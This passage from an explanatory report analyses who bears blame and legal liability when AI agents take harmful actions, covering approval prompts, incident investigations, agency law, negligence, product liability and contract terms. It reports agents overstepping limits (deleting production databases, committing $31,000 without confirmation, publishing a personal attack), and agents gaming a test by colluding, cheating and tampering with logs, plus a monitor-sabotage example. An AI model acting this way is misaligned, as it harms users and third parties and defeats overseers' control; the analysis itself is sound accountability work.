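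The certification rules help explain the focus on the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. People can reason the same way about access checks. Railway's check worked correctly. Amazon's did too, which made it easier for Amazon to describe the Kiro outage as "user error".

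Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the machine. Elish points out that the harm came to light only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. The machine had also failed to work as designed. Harm from permitted actions often has the opposite features. People notice it quickly, somebody nearby clicked something, and every access control worked as designed.

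By Elish's criteria, we would expect people who use agents to get most of the blame. The results so far are mixed. Many readers blamed Crane, but several headlines blamed the agent, an example of what Nissenbaum described as using the computer as a scapegoat. Both responses draw attention away from the companies that designed the system.

Someone in a moral crumple zone may still have done wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have braked in time. The safety driver was apparently watching a television show. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had relied on her to monitor an automated system, which people are known to do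 badly.

### When an approval makes someone responsible

Matthias's conditions of knowledge and control can serve as the basis of a test for approvals. The approver must know the consequence, have time to judge it and have the power to refuse. If one of these is missing through no fault of the approver's, the click is evidence of little more than that the software displayed a prompt.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes human approvers who had the power to refuse but very little basis for doing so. Operators of the Patriot missile system, which shot down allied aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They lacked training, and their displays were confusing and often wrong.

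Suppose the payroll firm's agent had asked permission for every step, and the employee had approved all 47. The first 46 steps list folders, check their sizes and clear temporary files. The last one deletes "old_exports", and the approval prompt shows the folder's name and size.

The approver knew the folder would be deleted but not that it held the only copy of the payroll. Nobody rushed her on any single prompt, but spending ten minutes checking each one would have taken nearly eight hours in total, longer than doing the job by hand. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. She was free to refuse, unless her manager treated every refusal as a delay.

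So her fault was approving the deletion of a large folder without opening it. That is a smaller fault than knowingly destroying the payroll, and an understandable one after 46 harmless prompts. If she had lacked access to the folder, or if the prompt had shown only the name of a script, she would bear little blame. If the prompt had stated that no other copy existed, she would bear much of the blame.

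People who approve small steps one at a time can also miss a problem that is visible only across many of them. An employee who approves 47 refunds of $49 may see everything relevant about each order and still not learn that the parcel-tracking system has failed. None of the prompts shows the total of $2,303. Whether she is at fault depends on whether she should have noticed the pattern. A running total on the screen would have made it much easier to notice.

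Grigorev is more blameworthy than either employee. He had time, could have refused, and could have checked what Terraform was about to remove, so he seems right to blame himself for the DataTalks.Club deletion.

The test applies to agent makers too. In Matthias's account, a manual transfers responsibility to the operator because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. A permission prompt can do the same only if it describes the consequence of approving. Relying on users or agents to ask for help at the right moment is no substitute for such a prompt. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence, so an agent may not ask its owner for help when it needs it.

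### Just culture

Blame also affects whether anyone hears about the next mistake. The employee can explain better than anyone why the deletion looked reasonable, but she has little reason to do so if she expects to lose her job. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommended a "just culture", in which people report their errors because they trust that they won't be punished for honest ones, while knowing that reckless conduct will be punished. He rejected a complete amnesty, which he thought workers would not find credible.

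He used a substitution test to separate honest errors from reckless ones. If a similar person with the same training and information would have done the same, punishing this one achieves little. Anthropic's experiment was close to such a test, and most of its testers let a clearly dangerous command through. The payroll employee, whose command looked far less dangerous, would easily pass.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the behaviour was acceptable. If a whole team has stopped reading prompts, every member passes, and a firm that relies on the result will excuse the team's drift. The test is more useful for showing that replacing the employee would not solve the problem.

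Dekker, who wrote *Just Culture*, is less confident that anyone can find the line between honest and reckless conduct. He thinks it matters more who gets to draw it. He would begin by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. After the payroll deletion, the staff need their wages, which the firm must pay. The employee has to explain fully what she saw and did, and whoever set up the agent's account should narrow its permissions.

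Aviation goes further and separates the safety investigation from any punishment. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, a party suing for damages can use much of the National Transportation Safety Board's factual material as evidence, but not its conclusions. Pilots can also report incidents confidentially to NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Litigants and prosecutors can still bring cases using their own evidence.

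A similar separation might have produced better evidence about PocketOS, because Crane and Railway both had reasons to be selective. An investigator whose conclusions neither could use in court would have had a better chance of obtaining the agent's full log and an explanation of Cursor's settings. But secrecy disadvantages injured outsiders, who may need the same records to prove a claim. Protecting people's statements and the investigator's conclusions, but not the logs, would reduce that disadvantage.

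### Managers who ignored warnings

System explanations can also protect powerful people from blame. If the Challenger disaster was due to culture and production pressure, perhaps nobody has to answer for overruling the engineers who warned about the seals. A company could attribute a deletion to "complexity" when a manager had read a warning about the agent's permissions and done nothing.

This is a fair criticism of some system explanations, but an examination of the system should include its managers. The early headlines about Three Mile Island left out the managers who kept the reactor running with a known fault. The test for approvals is also usually stricter for managers than for operators. A manager who receives a written warning knows about the problem, usually has weeks to act, and can withdraw a permission or pay for a backup. Just culture doesn't excuse ignoring such a warning,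 since Reason still supported punishing recklessness.

It is harder to decide what counts as ignoring a warning. A message that stands out after an accident may have been one of fifty at the time. Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe. Managers can still be at fault for failing to look into a warning, so their sincerity should not settle the matter. But an investigator would need to know who received the warning, what else they were told and what they would have had to give up to act on it.

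Dekker asks who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. In most companies managers do, and they are unlikely to put themselves on the wrong side of it. An internal review can easily find that a confirmation step was missing, but is less likely to find that an executive refused to pay for one.

### Independent investigation

On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR set out how outside researchers could investigate agents that act against people's intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether particular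 training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

Investigators would need a lot of access. METR's list includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

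Finding the cause matters for models for much the same reason as for people. Aditya and Gerson, who study how to diagnose model misbehaviour, give the example of a coding agent that puts a bug into the software that monitors it. The bug looks like sabotage, but the model may have been confused, and the two causes need different fixes.

A first attempt followed in August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days, according to the copy of their report on beSpacific (2026). They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent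 days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

Those are substantial findings for six days' work, but OpenAI had set the period the inquiry covered. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process. The inquiry could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but much less of what people at OpenAI had known or decided, such as whether a manager had ignored a warning.

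Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, because no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also wants the government to examine systemic failures as a step toward regulation.

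At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president called for reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making developers pay, and summarized the principle he wanted to apply to them as "If you break it, you pay for it", as reported by Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Aviation can have both investigations and compensation only because separate rules govern how evidence passes between them.

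METR's proposal concerns agents that defy people's intentions, and it focuses mostly on the model. An investigator of the PocketOS deletion would also have to ask why the token had such broad powers, who at Railway knew that the API bypassed the 48-hour delay, and how PocketOS had configured Cursor. The investigator would need access to four companies, and METR's proposal would barely cover three of them. A federal body would also probably not spend months on a small firm's database. A confidential reporting scheme like NASA's would suit such cases better, because each report takes few resources and people could also report near misses, such as a deletion that somebody refused at the 47th prompt.

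## How the law divides liability

A safety investigation can help prevent another deletion, but a company that wants compensation for lost data or money needs a legal claim. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so lawyers mostly argue from older rules about employees, negligence and defective products. Those rules differ between countries and between US states.

### Agency law and the limits of authority

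Agency law covers deals that a representative makes for someone else, the principal. A deal binds the principal if the representative had actual authority, meaning that the principal's words or conduct gave the representative good reason to think it could make the deal. If the representative lacked actual authority, the other side can rely on apparent authority by showing that it reasonably believed the representative had permission and that this belief came from something the principal did.

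Software is not a legal person, so a court could apply these rules to an AI agent only by analogy. *Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, describes a case that shows how a dispute could arise. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent contacted people involved in the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

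Heyneman had authorised the agent to look for a speaking slot, but he could argue strongly that he had never given it actual authority to buy a sponsorship. The businessman's better argument would be apparent authority, because Heyneman had let the agent negotiate for him. A court would probably consider the content of the messages and whether a reasonable person would expect an assistant looking for a speaking slot to commit $31,000.

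Sometimes the user authorises the type of deal but not its size. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user would find it hard to get out of the booking, because the hotel had no reason to doubt it.

Agency law also covers injuries. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A small departure from the job, called a detour, is still within that scope. The employer is not liable for wrongs the employee commits while off on business of their own, called a frolic. A delivery driver who hits a cyclist on the way to buy a coffee is probably on a detour, while one who has driven to another city to see a friend is on a frolic.

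The PocketOS agent looks more like the driver buying coffee, because it deleted the volume to get past a credential problem and so was still trying to do its task. By this reasoning, a car-rental firm that lost bookings could hold PocketOS responsible. But the rule makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit, and software owes nobody a duty of care, so a court would have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. PocketOS also couldn't use the rule to recover its own loss, because the rule makes the deployer liable for the agent.

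### Negligence

To succeed in a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that a person or company owed them a duty of care and took less care than was reasonable, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. The claim does not depend on treating the software as a person. The duty can be very general. In California, according to an analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves.

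Granting an agent permission for a harmful action may itself have been careless, so the permission does not show that anybody took care. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by an employee of a security company, argues that investigators will ask why an agent had more access than its job required. If a customer had sued over the Kiro outage, Amazon's explanation that someone had misconfigured the access controls might have sounded more like an admission than a defence.

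Foreseeability is harder, because nobody could have predicted the particular command that deleted the payroll folder. But the law professor Anat Lior has argued that courts can ask whether this type of failure was foreseeable, and Yao accepts that this would establish some duty of care. This seems the better approach, since a careless driver can be liable without foreseeing which pedestrian will step into the road. After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a coding agent destroying a database. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards. But Yao points out that foreseeability at this level does not help a court divide fault among several companies that could all have foreseen the same type of failure.

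Claimants may not need to explain how a model works to prove fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Lior compares such cases to an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the circumstances alone. This inference helps less when the agent's action was permitted. Running a red light is nearly always wrong, but deleting a folder is often what the user wanted, so the claimant would have to show why the agent or its maker should have treated this deletion differently.

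Negligence also leaves some losses with the victim. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders. The alternative is strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligent testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable.

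### Blaming the software

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46, passed as AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

In a case like PocketOS's, AB 316 would stop Anthropic or Cursor from arguing that the agent had acted on its own. Either company could still argue that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a readable file. The law might not apply to Railway, because a cloud host that receives a request from a customer's agent has not necessarily developed, modified or used that agent. Railway might therefore still be able to argue that a "rogue customer AI" was responsible, but evidence that PocketOS was careless would probably help it more.

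British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

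Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave misleading information, and that reasonable reliance on that information caused a loss. The tribunal found all of this proved. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

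*Moffatt v. Air Canada* has limited weight as a precedent for AI agents, although many people cite it as one. Hedley (2024), in a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. The chatbot also gave information and did not act on anybody's account. Still, other courts may reason similarly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

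The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson said in September that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the logs later showed it following someone's instructions. His account does not fit PocketOS or Summer Yue's inbox, where nobody had asked for the deletions. A company can be responsible for what its agent did even if it did not instruct the agent to do it.

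### Product liability

In a product liability case, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Two types of defect matter most for agents. A design defect makes a product more dangerous than it should be, and many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A warning defect means the manufacturer failed to tell users about a foreseeable risk.

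An agent that deletes a folder it has permission to delete is in a sense working properly, so the claimant has to show that a safer product would have asked for confirmation or limited what the agent could reach. Comparisons between products would help. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the same Claude model went too far much more often in Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, than in OpenHands. Railway provides an even clearer comparison, because its dashboard delayed deletions that its API carried out at once.

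It is not yet clear whether US courts will treat AI systems as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in Garcia v. Character.AI, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. The ruling came early in the case and did not find the chatbot defective.

In the United States, PocketOS would also face the economic loss rule, which most states apply in some form. Under this rule, a claimant generally cannot use negligence or product liability to recover financial losses unless there was an injury or damage to property other than the product itself. PocketOS mostly lost working time and perhaps some customers. It could argue that deleting a database damages property, but the law on whether data counts as property is unsettled, and PocketOS got its data back.

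### The EU directive and business data

The new EU rules are clearer and, for private individuals, more generous. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. If a defective model makes an agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the agent maker or the model developer, and no contract can limit that claim.

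Several of its rules suit permitted actions well:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The same reasoning could cover somebody who approves the 47th prompt without reading it.
- A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.
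- A court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
- A third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the injured person's own fault can.

Manufacturers also keep some defences. For example, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can remove this defence, however.

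A business like PocketOS gets almost no protection from these rules. Only natural persons (people, as opposed to companies) can claim, and they can claim for damage to data only if they do not use the data professionally. Physical property is covered even if it is used partly for work. If a freelance designer uses a laptop for both work and family photos, damage to the laptop is covered, but damage to a file used for both work and personal purposes is not. The directive's stated reason for the stricter rule on data is to prevent too many lawsuits.

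PocketOS would fail on both points. The incident also happened too early for the new rules to apply, and the directive does not treat a deletion as a material loss if the victim gets the data back at no cost. The people who arrived at rental counters and found no booking are natural persons, but they could not claim for a purely financial loss either. A user whose private documents are deleted from iCloud by an agent could have a claim under the new rules.

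The directive's exclusion of professional data and the US economic loss rule therefore have much the same effect, but both leave contract claims open. The directive also preserves claims under other national rules, such as negligence. PocketOS was a customer of Cursor and Railway, so it could bring claims under its contracts with them, subject to any limits those contain. PocketOS would find it much harder to hold Anthropic liable unless the two companies also had a contract.

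PocketOS could also try the kind of claim that Moffatt won. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, and many US states also allow negligent misrepresentation claims for such losses. PocketOS could point to Cursor's description of guardrails that can stop destructive commands. It would have to prove that the description was false, that Cursor was careless in making it, and that PocketOS reasonably relied on it. Cursor's obvious reply would be that guardrails that "can" stop destructive commands may still miss one.

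### Bills in Congress

Some proposed US laws would help businesses more. The *AI LEAD Act* has sections on the liability of developers and deployers "for harm to business or consumer", so it seems to cover firms as well as private individuals. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and allow private claimants to sue developers. It also includes a title on unconscionable limits to liability. Deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that they could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent, so the bill would direct many claims towards developers.

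The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on the difficulties with this approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed by making creators "liable for what they build and generate". But it is unclear whether a court would blame the company that built a model or the business that used it. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that if an agent did something that would be a crime for a human, current law might hold nobody liable.

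Two other proposals differ widely in scope. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It would be of little use to PocketOS, because its agent used a valid token. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, though a court would still have to decide whether the model had caused the loss.

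### The case for charging each party

The deployer decides whether to use an agent, what to connect it to and whether to keep another copy of the data. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* generalizes this as a "Downstream Principle", under which the party at the end of a chain of suppliers makes the final choice. That party can protect itself against one supplier's failure by using several, as a firm does when it stores a backup with a second company. Holding the deployer liable also prevents it from profiting from an agent while outsiders bear the harm from its mistakes. But the principle works badly when the deployer does not understand what it is accepting, as with Crane, who did not know what his token could do.

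The agent maker's software receives the model's output and runs the command, so it can stop the command before it reaches any other company's system. The maker decides which actions require approval and what the user sees when approving them. It can also learn from mistakes across thousands of customers, while a deployer may not see one until its own database is deleted. The maker's best defence is that it often cannot tell what a command will do, as with the web request that deleted PocketOS's volume, and that people who are asked to approve every request stop reading the prompts.

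A service provider knows what each of its operations does, and it can make mistakes reversible without predicting how a particular model will behave. The same safeguard protects customers from careless employees and faulty scripts. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API within about a week of the PocketOS deletion, so the change was evidently feasible. A provider can argue in its defence that it followed a valid request, and that some customers need data deleted immediately, for example for privacy.

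The case for holding the model developer liable rests on the developer's control over training and testing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, argues that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model. Improving the model also protects customers of every product that uses it. Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. But the developer does not know the details of a particular firm's systems, such as which folder holds its payroll. The Future of Life Institute separately proposes strict liability, but only for catastrophic harm, so the owner of a deleted database could not use it.

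### Comparing the cost of precautions

Each of these arguments is partly about who could have prevented the harm. Judge Learned Hand gave courts a way to compare precautions in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

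Most precautions prevent only some of the harm. If a precaution prevents a share $r$ of the expected loss, it is worth taking when $B < r \times P \times L$.

Suppose that mistaken deletions by agents cost each customer of a cloud host an average of $800 a year. The deployer can set up separate credentials, the service provider can add an undo window, and the model developer can improve the model. The table shows costs per customer per year, and each precaution prevents a fixed share of the losses that remain after the others.

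| Precaution | Who takes it | Cost | Share prevented | Loss prevented on its own | Loss prevented once the undo window exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Deployer | $600 | 80% | $640 | $64 |
| Undo window | Service provider | $10 | 90% | $720 | Already in place |
| Model improvements | Model developer | $5 | 30% | $240 | $24 |

Each precaution, taken alone, prevents more loss than it costs, so all three parties fail Hand's test if none of them has taken precautions. But once the undo window reduces the expected loss from $800 to $80, separate credentials would prevent only $64 of loss for $600, and the deployer would no longer be negligent for omitting them. Model improvements would still be worthwhile, since they would prevent $24 of loss for $5.

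Reasonable care for the deployer therefore depends on what the service provider has done. If the provider has not built the undo window, reasonable care requires the deployer to spend $600, even though the provider could have made that spending unnecessary for $10. A court could find both at fault, but it should be reluctant to put most of the loss on the deployer.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested a different approach, which is to place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. In this example, that is the service provider. The model improvements are cheaper in dollars but leave 70% of the loss. The total cost of the precautions and the remaining losses makes the comparison easier:

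| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| Separate credentials only | $600 | $160 | $760 |
| Model improvements only | $5 | $560 | $565 |
| Undo window only | $10 | $80 | $90 |
| Undo window and model improvements | $15 | $56 | $71 |
| All three | $615 | $11.20 | $626.20 |

If the law charged only the deployer, the deployer would have a reason to spend $600 and save $40 overall. If it charged only the service provider, the provider would have a reason to add the undo window, which would reduce the total to $90. But the provider cannot improve the model, so reaching $71 also requires some pressure on the model developer. The agent maker could reduce the remaining $56, but a confirmation step that prevented half of it would be worth adding only if it cost less than $28 a year, including the time people spend reading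 the prompts.

In theory, the parties could reach a similar result by bargaining. A deployer that expects to lose $800 should be willing to pay its host an extra $10 for an undo window, whoever is legally liable. But deployers will bargain for the window only if they know it is missing, and many don't find out until after a deletion.

The figures are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If separate credentials took an afternoon to set up and then cost less than $64 a year, they would be worth having alongside the undo window. The cheapest cost avoider may also be different for lost money than for deleted data. An undo window doesn't help with an email that somebody has already read or a cryptocurrency transfer like Lobstar Wilde's, so limits on the agent's access or spending are more valuable in those cases.

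### Yao's interaction-based framework

Yao's June 2026 paper *Acting with AI* focuses less on cost than on how the person and the AI system divided the planning. It distinguishes three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, and ordinary product rules apply. In collaborative planning, either the person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI recommends an action and the person carries it out. In "autonomous drift" (unrelated to organisational drift), the AI replaces the person's goal with another one.

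Yao wants courts to classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by asking four questions that the agent's log can answer:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and granted permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? High-risk steps include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment.

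If a chain connects the user's goal to the harmful step, the agent was choosing a means to that goal. Yao then applies a control test from agency law, under which a client who tells an independent contractor what to achieve, but not how, is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent instead substituted its own goal, Yao treats the step as a frolic. The user's liability ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a design that allowed the substitution without a check.

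The Davos sponsorship falls under the control test because it was a means of getting Heyneman into the event. The agent also made a large financial commitment without confirmation. Yao would therefore consider charging the developer, tool provider or deployer that let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay, he would bear more of the fault.

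The payroll deletion gets a similar result. The employee set a goal, deleting the folder helped achieve it, the account allowed the deletion, and the agent did not ask before doing something irreversible. But the deletion was irreversible only because the firm had no second copy, which the agent maker could not have known. The third question is hard to answer for PocketOS because the token allowed the deletion, but nobody had given the agent that token for its task.

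One incident can also involve more than one type of interaction. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, respond to other developers and write a blog, but had not reviewed the post. Yao classifies the original task as collaborative planning and sees a shift towards autonomous drift when the agent wrote the attack. Its publication raises the question of whether the product should have required approval.

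Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers from these cases. An agent should describe high-risk actions and get confirmation before taking them. It should show its sources and uncertainty when it gives advice, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The company that controls the logging must also keep records that reveal tampering. If records are missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt that company's case. The tribunal in Moffatt drew this kind of inference when Air Canada provided no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been.

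The standard is practical because a court can check whether a product has these features without understanding the model. Confirmation steps may not help much, though, if users approve actions out of habit. Yao acknowledges this risk and also that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

The analogy with contractors is weaker. When a client is not liable for a contractor's methods, the injured person can usually sue the contractor. An AI agent has no money and cannot be a defendant, so someone else has to take its place. Yao chooses the developer or deployer, which may be good policy but does not follow from the contractor rule. The analogy with frolics has the same problem, since an employee on a frolic remains personally liable. "Developer" is also too broad to settle a dispute between Cursor, which decides when its agent asks for confirmation, and Anthropic, which trains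 the model.

### Kolt's agency problems and Delegation Rights

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems with agents that have information their users lack, exercise discretion and may not be loyal to the people they act for. People usually manage these problems in human representatives through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these remedies may work poorly for AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. Withholding a bonus, for example, can penalize an employee but not an AI agent.

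In Anthropic's experiment, most professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command. This is a serious problem for Yao's standard, which relies heavily on users to monitor risky steps. Kolt still supports liability, along with better ways to see what agents are doing. His work gives a reason to place legal duties on the companies involved with an agent, but it helps less in dividing a particular loss among them.

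*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a more specific division for agents that work inside a user's account on someone else's platform. Certified agents would have protected access, and responsibility would fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk, which is close to Calabresi's idea. The agent maker would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authorised scope, privacy breaches and missing logs. The platform would be responsible for negligent security and for unfairly excluding certified agents. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions, intentional misuse and knowingly overriding required warnings.

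In the PocketOS case, this would place much of the responsibility on Cursor, because nobody had authorised the agent to delete anything. Railway's position is less clear, since the lack of an undo window is not obviously a security failure. The table of responsibilities has no entry for a model developer that is separate from the agent maker. It also makes account holders responsible mainly for deliberate or knowing conduct, so it does not clearly cover a company that carelessly leaves a powerful token in a readable file. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not produce a unique liability rule.

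The outcome of the payroll case is also uncertain under their approach. The agent had permission to delete the folder and was following an instruction, so the maker could argue it stayed within its authorised scope. The employee had no fraudulent intent and overrode no warning. Unless the certification rules required confirmation before an important deletion, as Zhang and Xu recommend, the firm would probably bear the loss.

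## Contracts and insurance

The payroll firm may have agreed to bear its own loss when it accepted its suppliers' standard terms. When a deployer loses its own data or money, the suppliers will rely on those terms first, and the terms often limit claims so much that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost. The deployer bears whatever it can't recover, unless an insurance policy covers it. The terms generally don't limit claims by outsiders, who never agreed to them.

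### What the standard terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that buy access to its models. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* covers companies that use its product Cursor. Railway is a cloud host, and its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) covers its larger customers. An indemnity (last row of the table) is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages.

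| | Anthropic | Anysphere | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's responsibility | All activity under its account | Its use of the product and of the code suggested | All uses of the service |
| Lost data | Excluded, in a list of indirect losses | Excluded, whether direct or indirect | Excluded |
| Cap on what the supplier pays | Previous 12 months' fees | Previous 12 months' fees | Previous 12 months' fees |
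| Effect of gross negligence | No stated exception | Lifts the cap but not the exclusion of lost data | Lifts both |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |

All three companies also disclaim most warranties and provide their services "as is". OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 had the same twelve-month cap, according to Hua and colleagues.

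Two clauses in Anysphere's agreement matter for a deletion like the one at PocketOS. A customer that lets Cursor run code without confirmation assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss, and is "solely responsible for any impact". But Anysphere also warrants that the product will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation promises guardrails against destructive commands and they fail, the customer could argue breach of contract, though it would still have to overcome the exclusion of lost data. Nobody has published which terms PocketOS had accepted, and they may have been the different terms for smaller customers.

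The indemnities favor Railway. Its enterprise customers must cover claims that outsiders bring against Railway because of the customer's negligence, and the liability cap does not apply. If a car-rental firm sued Railway over lost bookings, a customer in PocketOS's position could have to pay Railway's costs without limit, while its own claim against Railway would be capped at a year's fees.

Under the clause on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and they are responsible for the actions it takes on their behalf. They must also set limits, review its actions and take responsibility for its purchases. The clause has no exception for an agent that ignores an instruction, as Summer Yue's did. A user could argue that such an action was not "on your behalf", but OpenAI would reply that the user had granted the access.

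Some of these limits may be unenforceable. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for US customers, does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. Few such disputes will produce public rulings, though, because Anthropic sends them to private arbitration.

### A $400,000 loss

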